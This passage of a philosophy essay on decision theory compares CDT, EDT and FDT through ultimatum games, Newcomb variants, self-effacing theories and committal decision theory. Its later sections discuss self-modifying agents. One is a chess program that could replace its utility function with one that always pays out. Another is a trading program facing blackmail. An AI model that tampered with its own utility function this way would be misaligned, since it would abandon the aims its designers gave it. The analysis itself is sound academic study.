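Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a mind reader could punish the followers of any decision procedure. The followers of any procedure can also do badly in a game whose payoffs don't depend on how the player reasons. Suppose someone works out in advance which of two doors the procedure is more likely to lead a player to open, and puts $100 behind the other. If the procedure's followers open the left-hand door with probability x, and x is at least 1/2, the money goes behind the right-hand door. They win (1 − x) × $100 on average, which is at most $50, while someone who always opens the right-hand door wins $100. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* made a similar point about any procedure whose output someone else can compute.

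This doesn't make all procedures equally good, because such traps may be rare. Suppose one procedure wins 90 on average in ordinary problems and nothing in a trap built against it, while another wins 60 in ordinary problems and 100 in that trap. The first is better overall if the trap makes up less than about 23% of the problems people face. Another commenter compared calling an agent more rational in a given case to calling the purchase of a lottery ticket rational because the ticket won.

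### The symmetrical ultimatum game

The post's main example is less artificial than a trap. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the two numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose one player follows logical decision theory (LDT), the family of theories that includes FDT, and knows who or what the other player is. If the other player is a rock with "$9" painted on it, she can do no better than name $1, so the rock gets $9. She has no reason to punish a rock, just as a farmer has no reason to refuse a poor harvest. Against a follower of CDT, she names $9 and leaves him $1. Against another LDT follower, she can expect at most $5, because the game is symmetrical and the two can win at most $10 between them. The rock therefore does better against an LDT follower than another LDT follower does.

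| Player | Wins against a $9 rock | Wins against an LDT follower | Wins against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 rock | $0 | $9 | $0 |
| $1 rock | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| LDT follower | $1 | At most $5 | At most $5 |

But according to the post, the LDT follower would refuse to give in to anyone who learned this and therefore made himself insist on $9 like the rock, or sent a robot programmed to do so. If she names $5, for example, the total is $14 and both get nothing. Like the aunt who wants sincere affection, her response depends on why the other player changed.

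The post extends the result to any agent X by showing that there is always a game in which something simpler does better than X. Suppose X always names $1 against the $9 rock. Then the rock wins $9 in a game against X, while X can average no more than $5 in the same game because it is playing its own copy. Suppose instead that X names more than $1 against the rock 30% of the time. Then X averages $0.70 against the rock, while a player who always names $1 gets $1.

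One commenter objected that the game against an LDT follower isn't a fair problem. A natural rock and a man who has turned himself into one both insist on $9, but only the rock gets it, so the payoff depends on more than the player's choice. Someone replied in the thread that if playing against an LDT follower is unfair, LDT followers shouldn't count as fair players either. Playing against someone who reasons as you do seems a reasonable problem.

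The objection is right about an opponent who treats natural and artificial rocks differently. But suppose X gives in to anyone it expects to insist on $9, whatever made them insist. The payoff then seems to depend only on the number the other player names, and the problem remains. The rock still wins $9 against X, and X still wins at most $5 against its copy, since two copies can't both get $9.

A better defence of LDT is that the rock and the LDT follower aren't in equivalent positions. If the LDT follower has to play her own copy, perhaps the rock should too, and two $9 rocks playing each other win nothing. When Yudkowsky and Soares defined fair problems, they left open which positions count as equivalent. Until someone can answer that in general, the ultimatum game shows that LDT doesn't win every game people might reasonably play, but not that anyone has reason to turn into a rock.

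### When rational people get cancer more often

Good reasoners might also be worse off without anyone punishing them. *When to take one box, when to take two*, by the statistician Radford Neal, describes someone who notices that rational people get cancer more often than irrational people. A healthy irrational person might take a rational person's cancer as a sign of poor reasoning, but the pattern may have an ordinary explanation, such as a gene that affects both how people think and their risk of cancer.

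Suppose people with the gene have a 50% chance of cancer and people without it have a 5% chance. If 80% of good reasoners and 20% of bad ones have the gene, 41% of good reasoners will get cancer and only 14% of bad ones. But a good reasoner who takes a pill that destroys her ability to reason keeps the genes she was born with, so her chance of cancer is still 41%. The demon's victim, by contrast, has a reason to take the pill because the demon will respond to its effect on her brain.

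A statistical link between good reasoning and misfortune therefore isn't enough to justify giving up good reasoning. One also has to know whether giving it up would reduce the misfortune. Researchers could test this by giving the pill to randomly chosen people. The pill wouldn't change how many of them got cancer in the gene case, but it would reduce how many the demon tortured.

Neal uses a related case to argue against EDT. He imagines a lesion that causes cancer and also makes people more likely to use a decision rule, perhaps CDT, under which smoking is rational. Everyone wants to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, had called it absurd that a lesion could work this way, because it would also have to promote smoking among people who didn't know about it. Neal replies that we can imagine that everyone knows about the lesion. He thinks one should smoke,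 and that a smoker who gets cancer can blame the lesion.

He admits it is less clear whether the non-smokers could have done better. People without the lesion tend to lack the clear thinking that leads others to smoke, so they would have needed unusual effort to choose differently. A critic of CDT might call these same people the clear thinkers, and we couldn't tell from the cancer figures who was right.

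Neal's next case is closer to Newcomb's problem. A predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population take one box, and nobody's box if most take two. Suppose there are two towns of 100 people. In one, 80 people take one box, and in the other only 20 do.

| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Town where 80 people take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
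| Town where 20 people take one box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both towns together | $800,000 | $201,000 |

In each town, two-boxers are $1,000 richer than their one-boxing neighbours. Across the towns, however, one-boxers are much richer on average, because most of them live in the rich one. As Neal points out, either everyone in a town gets the million or nobody does, so one-boxers can't criticise their two-boxing neighbours for being poor.

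Neal thinks the same reasoning supports two-boxing when a predictor judges individuals by categories such as their religion or their bowling scores. A follower of FDT could often agree, because a predictor who looks at bowling scores isn't modelling anybody's decision procedure. If the predictor instead simulates the agent's thoughts, Neal recommends one-boxing even under CDT. The agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. So followers of CDT and FDT may agree about more versions of Newcomb's problem than they expect, once they know how the predictor works.

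### Whose winnings to compare

They still disagree about which agents one may fairly compare. Lewis and Chloe compare people who have the same money in front of them and differ only in what they do. Erica compares people with the same options and evidence, even if one of them is more likely to have a full box. Yudkowsky, Soares and Greene compare people from before the prediction, so that their different ways of deciding can affect what the predictor does.

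| What the comparison keeps the same | Newcomb's problem | Fred's transparent boxes | Chappell's demon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the act | Two-boxers do better | Two-boxers do better | No choice on Friday helps |
| Options and evidence | One-boxers do better | Two-boxers do better | No choice on Friday helps |
| Only the situation before the prediction or scan | One-boxers do better | One-boxers do better | Bad reasoners do better |

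Each comparison needs a defence that doesn't just appeal to the answers it gives. Chloe has to explain why someone should take envelope X when a guaranteed $20 would leave them better off on average. Erica has to explain why a million matters to the comparison when Fred can see it but not when it is inside a closed box. People who start the comparison before the prediction have to exclude the demon, or they will recommend bad reasoning as a model. They do this by requiring problems to be fair, but the ultimatum game shows how hard fairness is to define.

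Which people to compare may depend on the purpose of the comparison. A parent teaching her daughter how to make decisions can reasonably compare people from before any prediction is made, because what she teaches may affect what a predictor later foresees. Twenty years later, the daughter faces two boxes and can't change what is in them. A follower of CDT thinks she should now compare only the acts still open to her, while a follower of FDT thinks she should choose by the same comparison her parent used. Her winnings can't show which of them is right until they agree on whose winnings to compare with hers.

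## Whether a decision procedure that rejects itself can be rational

If followers of CDT and FDT can't agree on whose winnings to compare, they might instead apply each theory to the question of which theory to follow. A theory that recommended adopting its rival could still be correct, because adopting a theory is an act with effects, and the theory may recommend it only because of those effects.

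A claim is self-refuting if its truth would make it false, like "all general claims are false". A theory is self-effacing if it implies that people should stop believing or following it. Suppose falling asleep soon would be best for a tired man, but trying to sleep keeps him awake. He should stop trying, and perhaps forget about it, but sleep would still be best for him.

Parfit calls a theory "indirectly self-defeating" if, on the definition Darwall quotes, people who try to achieve the aims it gives them will, on the whole, achieve them less well. Rabinowicz (2016) contrasts this with direct self-defeat, in which people frustrate the theory's aims by actually complying with it. Parfit's example of indirect self-defeat is consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever has the best outcome for everyone. People who constantly pursue the best outcome tend to be bad at close relationships,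 which makes the outcome worse. A consequentialist can therefore consistently wish that fewer people thought like consequentialists.

### Kagan's dilemma

Gauthier originally used the self-interest theory's self-effacing character to argue for his own theory of rationality. As Parfit reconstructs the argument, we begin by accepting the self-interest theory. Changing our view of rationality is also an act, and we would do better if we believed Gauthier's theory. So, according to the self-interest theory, we should believe that Gauthier's theory is true, and Gauthier concluded that it is.

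The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out in a letter to Parfit that the argument fails whether or not the self-interest theory is true. The self-interest theory and Gauthier's theory contradict each other about, for example, whether the farmer should return his neighbour's help, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the self-interest theory is false, Gauthier's might be true, but the recommendation of a false theory is no evidence for it.

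Kagan's dilemma leaves open whether Gauthier's theory is true. It also applies only when a theory recommends believing a rival, not when it recommends a method. A driver may think the best time to change her oil depends on a dozen things, but still change it every 10,000 miles to avoid working it out. She can follow this rule even though she knows it is sometimes wrong. Similarly, a decision procedure can be useful without being a true account of which acts are rational.

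Gauthier later stopped relying on the self-interest theory. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes Gauthier's later test, on which the correct theory is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. Gauthier credits Parfit with the idea of starting from an aim. This version avoids Kagan's dilemma because it doesn't use a possibly false theory to justify another.

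Parfit thinks Gauthier still needs the premise that if it is in our interests to believe that certain acts are rational, then they are rational. Gauthier himself gave a counterexample, in which a demon rewards people for various beliefs about rationality. He said that it would then be rational to hold false beliefs about rationality. The demon's reward gives people a reason to acquire these beliefs, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

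The point holds even without a demon, since contradictory beliefs might benefit different people. A reckless gambler might live better if he thought that taking risks was irrational, and a timid clerk might live better if he thought the opposite, but they can't both be right. Parfit concludes that, without the missing premise, Gauthier has shown at most that the belief that keeping promises is always rational is a useful illusion.

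Gauthier could reply that his test is about obeying a theory, not believing it. This answers the case of a demon who rewards beliefs. But another demon could reward everyone who obeys alphabetical decision theory, and by Gauthier's test it would then be the correct theory in that demon's world. To avoid this, Gauthier would have to exclude rewards for using a particular procedure, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they limit their claims to fair problems.

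### When a theory recommends itself

In 1982, the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem, so one can ask whether a theory recommends itself. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) makes the question precise using complete strategies, which specify what to do in every possible decision problem. Anyone who follows a decision theory carries out such a strategy. The theory is self-recommending for a person if, given her beliefs and desires, no other strategy has a higher expected utility when calculated by the theory's own method.

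No sensible decision theory recommends itself to everyone. Suppose a woman knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better by always betting on heads than by following any good decision theory. Someone who expects her desires to change, or expects to break the theory's rules, may also have reason to prefer a different strategy. Meacham therefore considers only people who will revise their beliefs properly, keep the same desires and follow the theory.

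EDT and CDT can both fail even for these people. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a follower of EDT takes both boxes, so she usually finds only $1,000. But before she sees the boxes, EDT gives a higher expected utility to a strategy of leaving the $1,000.

CDT fails in a case called Satan's Apple, from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts one of the halves in half, and so on forever. He offers Eve the pieces faster and faster and finishes within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is a loss of 10.

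Whichever other pieces Eve takes, one more can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so she always does better by accepting the piece in front of her. But if she accepts every piece, she gets 1 − 10 = −9, which she could have foreseen. If she had stopped after ten pieces, she would have got about 0.999 and stayed in Eden. A follower of CDT would therefore prefer, in advance, to use a different rule.

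### Agents who can't bind themselves

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's loss on her inability to bind herself, not on decision theory. If she could, she would irrevocably commit at the start to taking some finite number of pieces. They say that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham generalizes this into the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

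He shows that this principle would help EDT more than CDT. In a case from Arntzenius, someone bets on ten baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she is going to win, she would rather win $2, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1. Under EDT, she therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 in total, while a follower of CDT bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to gain $7.

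A follower of EDT who could bind herself before hearing from the predictor would also commit to betting on the Yankees, so under the principle, EDT's loss doesn't count against it. The same is true of EDT's poor result with transparent boxes. But CDT's poor result in Newcomb's problem still counts against it if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, since no commitment could influence the forecast. Followers of CDT would then still have to explain why they aren't rich, and could no longer use two good examples of EDT doing badly.

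Meacham rejects the principle because letting someone bind herself gives her extra options, which changes the problem. He compares this with a defence of CDT in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicted the man would choose. Under CDT, any reason the man has to expect to go to one city is a reason to go to the other. In a longer version, he is an hour's walk from either city, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside in five hours. He wanders back and forth for four hours before heading for the nearer city.

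Some philosophers reply that the man could decide by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, which would give him a 50% chance of surviving. But he doesn't have such a coin. Meacham points out that omniscience would be useful too, but we still expect a decision theory to give good advice to people who lack it. He thinks it should likewise give good advice to people who can't bind themselves.

Being unable to bind oneself would be a good excuse if no rule could avoid the bad result without it. But Meacham describes one that can, which he calls committal decision theory. It scores a complete strategy S by

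Σ c₀(w given S) × u₀(w),

where the sum covers every way w that the world could be, c₀ is the agent's initial probability, and u₀ is her initial utility. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. Eve would stop after a finite number of pieces without having committed herself to anything. (No number is best, since one more piece is always slightly better, so she has to settle for one that is good enough.)

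Committal decision theory resembles Greene's inceptive maximisation, and it has its own drawbacks. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink once she is there. Meacham accepts that this result is counterintuitive.

No rule of choice protects the woman from Chappell's demon, so by Meacham's standard her torture doesn't count against any particular decision theory.

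The demon example also shows why we can't require a theory to recommend itself in every possible world. If someone paid a fortune to everyone who followed a different theory, a theory that still recommended itself would fail to take the money into account.

### What a follower of CDT would become

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider how a follower of CDT would change itself if it could. They imagine a program that can rewrite its own code and will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

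Before it is copied, the program can rewrite itself so that it will cooperate. The copy will inherit the change, so rewriting makes both cooperate and raises the program's payoff from 1 to 2. CDT therefore recommends rewriting.

Suppose the program misses this opportunity and gets another one after it has been copied. It can no longer influence the copy, so CDT now recommends leaving the code alone and defecting, as it did for the twins who reason alike. The program and its copy each get 1.

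Soares and Fallenstein generalise from this example. A follower of CDT that can rewrite itself at time t will become an agent that always does what, at t, it would have had the best causal reason to commit to doing. This agent does well when others base their predictions on information they get after t, but it still does badly when they got their information earlier, because nothing it did at t could have influenced that information.

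Suppose a follower of CDT can change her decision procedure on Wednesday. One predictor scanned her brain on Tuesday, and another will scan it on Thursday. Both predictors are 99% accurate, and on Friday each gives her a Newcomb problem with the usual amounts.

On Wednesday, she can still influence the Thursday scan. If she becomes someone who will take one box from the second predictor, she causes that predictor to expect one-boxing and probably fill the box. But she can't influence the Tuesday scan, so planning to leave the first predictor's $1,000 would only lose her that money. So she makes herself someone who takes both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second.

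| Agent | Tuesday's predictor | Thursday's predictor | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT throughout | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Follows CDT and changes on Wednesday | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Follows FDT throughout | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The modified agent's choice depends on when a predictor got her information, not on when she uses it. The agent will take both boxes even if the first predictor waits until Friday morning to study Tuesday's scan.

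Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who exploits this. He has a copy of a trading program's original code and can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides, the program can rewrite itself to refuse.

The blackmailer knows about this chance, so he uses the old code to predict whether the program will take it. Under CDT, the program reasons that it can't influence this prediction. If he is going to release the virus anyway, becoming a refuser would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the program might pay $49 million to avoid this change. Under FDT, the program reasons that its decision and the blackmailer's prediction have the same source, so it makes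 itself refuse and he leaves it alone.

### Whether this counts against CDT

Soares and Fallenstein think that a decision procedure's rejection of itself counts against it. They consider a program that uses causal decision theory (CDT) and will be copied, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. The program wants the same thing before and after the copying, and the game is the same, but CDT recommends cooperating at first and defecting later. They conclude that programmers can't start with CDT and leave a self-modifying program to correct the mistake, because the successor it prefers would keep part of the mistake.

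A defender of CDT can answer that the recommendation changes because what the agent can influence has changed. It makes sense to insure a house before a fire, but a policy that starts the day after won't cover the damage. She can also say that, with the right rewards, it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything. If a millionaire will give someone his fortune for sincerely believing that whales are fish, acquiring the belief may be rational, but it will still be false. Likewise, it may be rational to become a one-boxer even if one-boxing is irrational.

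This reply resembles Kagan's dilemma. If CDT is true, some acts of the successor it recommends are irrational, and if CDT is false, its recommendation is no evidence for the successor. Defenders of FDT also can't claim CDT's support, because a follower of CDT who could become a follower of FDT on Wednesday would rather become an agent that still takes both boxes when the prediction was made on Tuesday.

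However, the reply treats all rewards alike. Believing that whales are fish helps an agent only if someone happens to reward that belief, whereas CDT's successor does better than CDT whenever someone accurately predicts its choices from later information and rewards cooperation or one-boxing. The successor's advantage is therefore much broader, and it doesn't depend on anyone caring how the agent reasons.

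This is good evidence that CDT isn't the best procedure to build into an agent that others will predict, and someone designing such an agent should count that as a serious defect. But a philosopher who uses CDT only to judge which act is rational in a given situation can accept that people should train themselves to use another procedure, as Parfit does with the self-interest theory. She has to give up the idea that the correct account of rational acts is also the best decision procedure.

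### When an agent will leave itself alone

CDT's successor is useful because other people respond to how the agent makes decisions. If nobody does, an agent usually has much less reason to change itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a result about this kind of world. At each step, their agent acts in the world and can also replace its policy, the rule that determines its acts, or its utility function. It adds up the utility of every step, but gives less weight to later ones:

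u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Each u is between 0 and 1, and so is the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, an agent that gets 1 at every step has a total of 10.

One of their examples is a program that values winning at chess. It finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose it now averages 0.5 per step, for a total of 5, and would average only 0.1 by its original standard if it stopped caring about winning. Its decision depends on how it evaluates the future:

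| How the program evaluates the future | Value of staying the same | Value of the change | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 | Changes itself |
| By its present utility function, assuming it will play as it does now | 5 | 5 | Either |
| By its present utility function, foreseeing how it will play | 5 | 1 | Stays the same |

Everitt and colleagues call these agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will do equally well in the situations it actually meets. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

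The proof assumes "modification-independence". What the agent observes next can depend on what it has done in the world, but not on how it has rewritten itself. The agent's utility function also can't reward or punish self-modification. Everitt and colleagues consider the assumption about observations reasonable if the agent's internal workings are sufficiently protected from the environment.

Chappell's demon breaks this assumption. Imagine two women who have done the same things in the world, except that one has rewritten her mind so that she reasons badly. The demon tortures only the one who still reasons well, so the rewrite affects what each woman experiences next. Suppose a day is normally worth 0.9 to a good reasoner and 0.6 to a bad one, but the demon, if he exists, comes every day and reduces a good reasoner's day to 0.2. With γ at 0.9, reasoning well is worth 9 without the demon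 and 2 with him, while reasoning badly is worth 6 either way. A realistic agent should therefore keep reasoning well if there is no demon, but make herself irrational if there is one.

If taking the pill were an act in the world, like drinking a glass of water, the demon could respond to it, but this wouldn't save the assumption. In this model, an agent chooses her acts and her next policy separately, so she could take the pill and go on reasoning well. She would then only be pretending to be irrational, which doesn't fool the demon.

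The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also breaks the assumption. She will pick up a man who has just made himself into someone who pays his debts, but not a man who has behaved identically and hasn't changed. But the first man has to change only what he will do in town, and can keep reasoning well about everything else.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The proof also assumes that the agent always chooses the best available option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this assumption. Their agent may choose an option whose total discounted value is up to ε below the best. If it can't rewrite itself, it never loses more than ε from any point onwards. If it can, the possible loss from step t onwards rises to

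ε ÷ γ^(t−1),

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent could lose.

The loss can grow because a disaster far in the future has little effect on a discounted total today. A policy can therefore be within ε of the best option now even if it eventually makes the agent behave terribly. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it is 10, the most the agent can lose.

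Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and the limit doesn't grow over time. The agent has no reason to become worse by its own standard, which is nearly correct. Tětek and colleagues find that mistaken beliefs about the world and excessive impatience also don't cause growing losses.

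These are worst cases, and most agents that make small mistakes might do much better. Tětek and colleagues also keep the assumption that self-modification has no direct effect on the world, so their result doesn't cover the demon's visit. But it does identify a risk for the woman after he has gone, because if some of her later decisions are about whether to take more pills, one bad decision could make all the ones after it worse. The earlier calculations leave out this risk. In them, the pill makes each of her later decisions worse by the same average amount.

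### How to judge a change

The chess program's hedonistic reasoning shows why an agent should judge a change by the aims it has beforehand. Otherwise almost any change would look good if it made the agent pleased with the result. Parfit, Gauthier, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Greene can all accept this, but they may disagree about what those aims are. On the self-interest theory, the aim is one's own welfare. If welfare is just happiness, a novelist might have good reason to take a pill that makes him content to watch television. Parfit notes that Gauthier instead measures utility by a person's present considered preferences. If the novelist most wants to finish his book, Gauthier can advise him against the pill.

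The agent should also rely on the beliefs it has before the change. On Saturday, a dream may make the woman certain that the pill was a good idea, but that doesn't affect whether taking it on Thursday was rational. If the demon dies unexpectedly on Thursday night, her decision turns out badly, but it was still reasonable. Gauthier's versions (A), (B) and (C) differ on the separate question of whether her later acts are rational.

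Agreeing on aims and beliefs doesn't settle every case. The blackmailed program has the same information under CDT and FDT, but only FDT treats the blackmailer's prediction as depending on the program's decision to change. Greene and Meacham raise a further difficulty because they assess plans from before the moment of change, possibly from long before Thursday.

The agent should count every later decision that the change makes worse as a disadvantage, and compare the change with alternatives such as pretending or signing a contract. All these positions can accept this, but they will often disagree about how much the agent would gain, as followers of CDT and FDT do about the pill that makes people pay their debts.

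Being able to reverse a change normally limits the harm it does, but it can also remove the benefit, as it would for the threat-ignorer on the island. Parfit gives temporary dispositions more attention than Gauthier, who compares only permanent ones when he defends keeping promises. The threat-ignorer would have done best with a disposition that he couldn't drop at will but that ended by itself when the rescue party landed.
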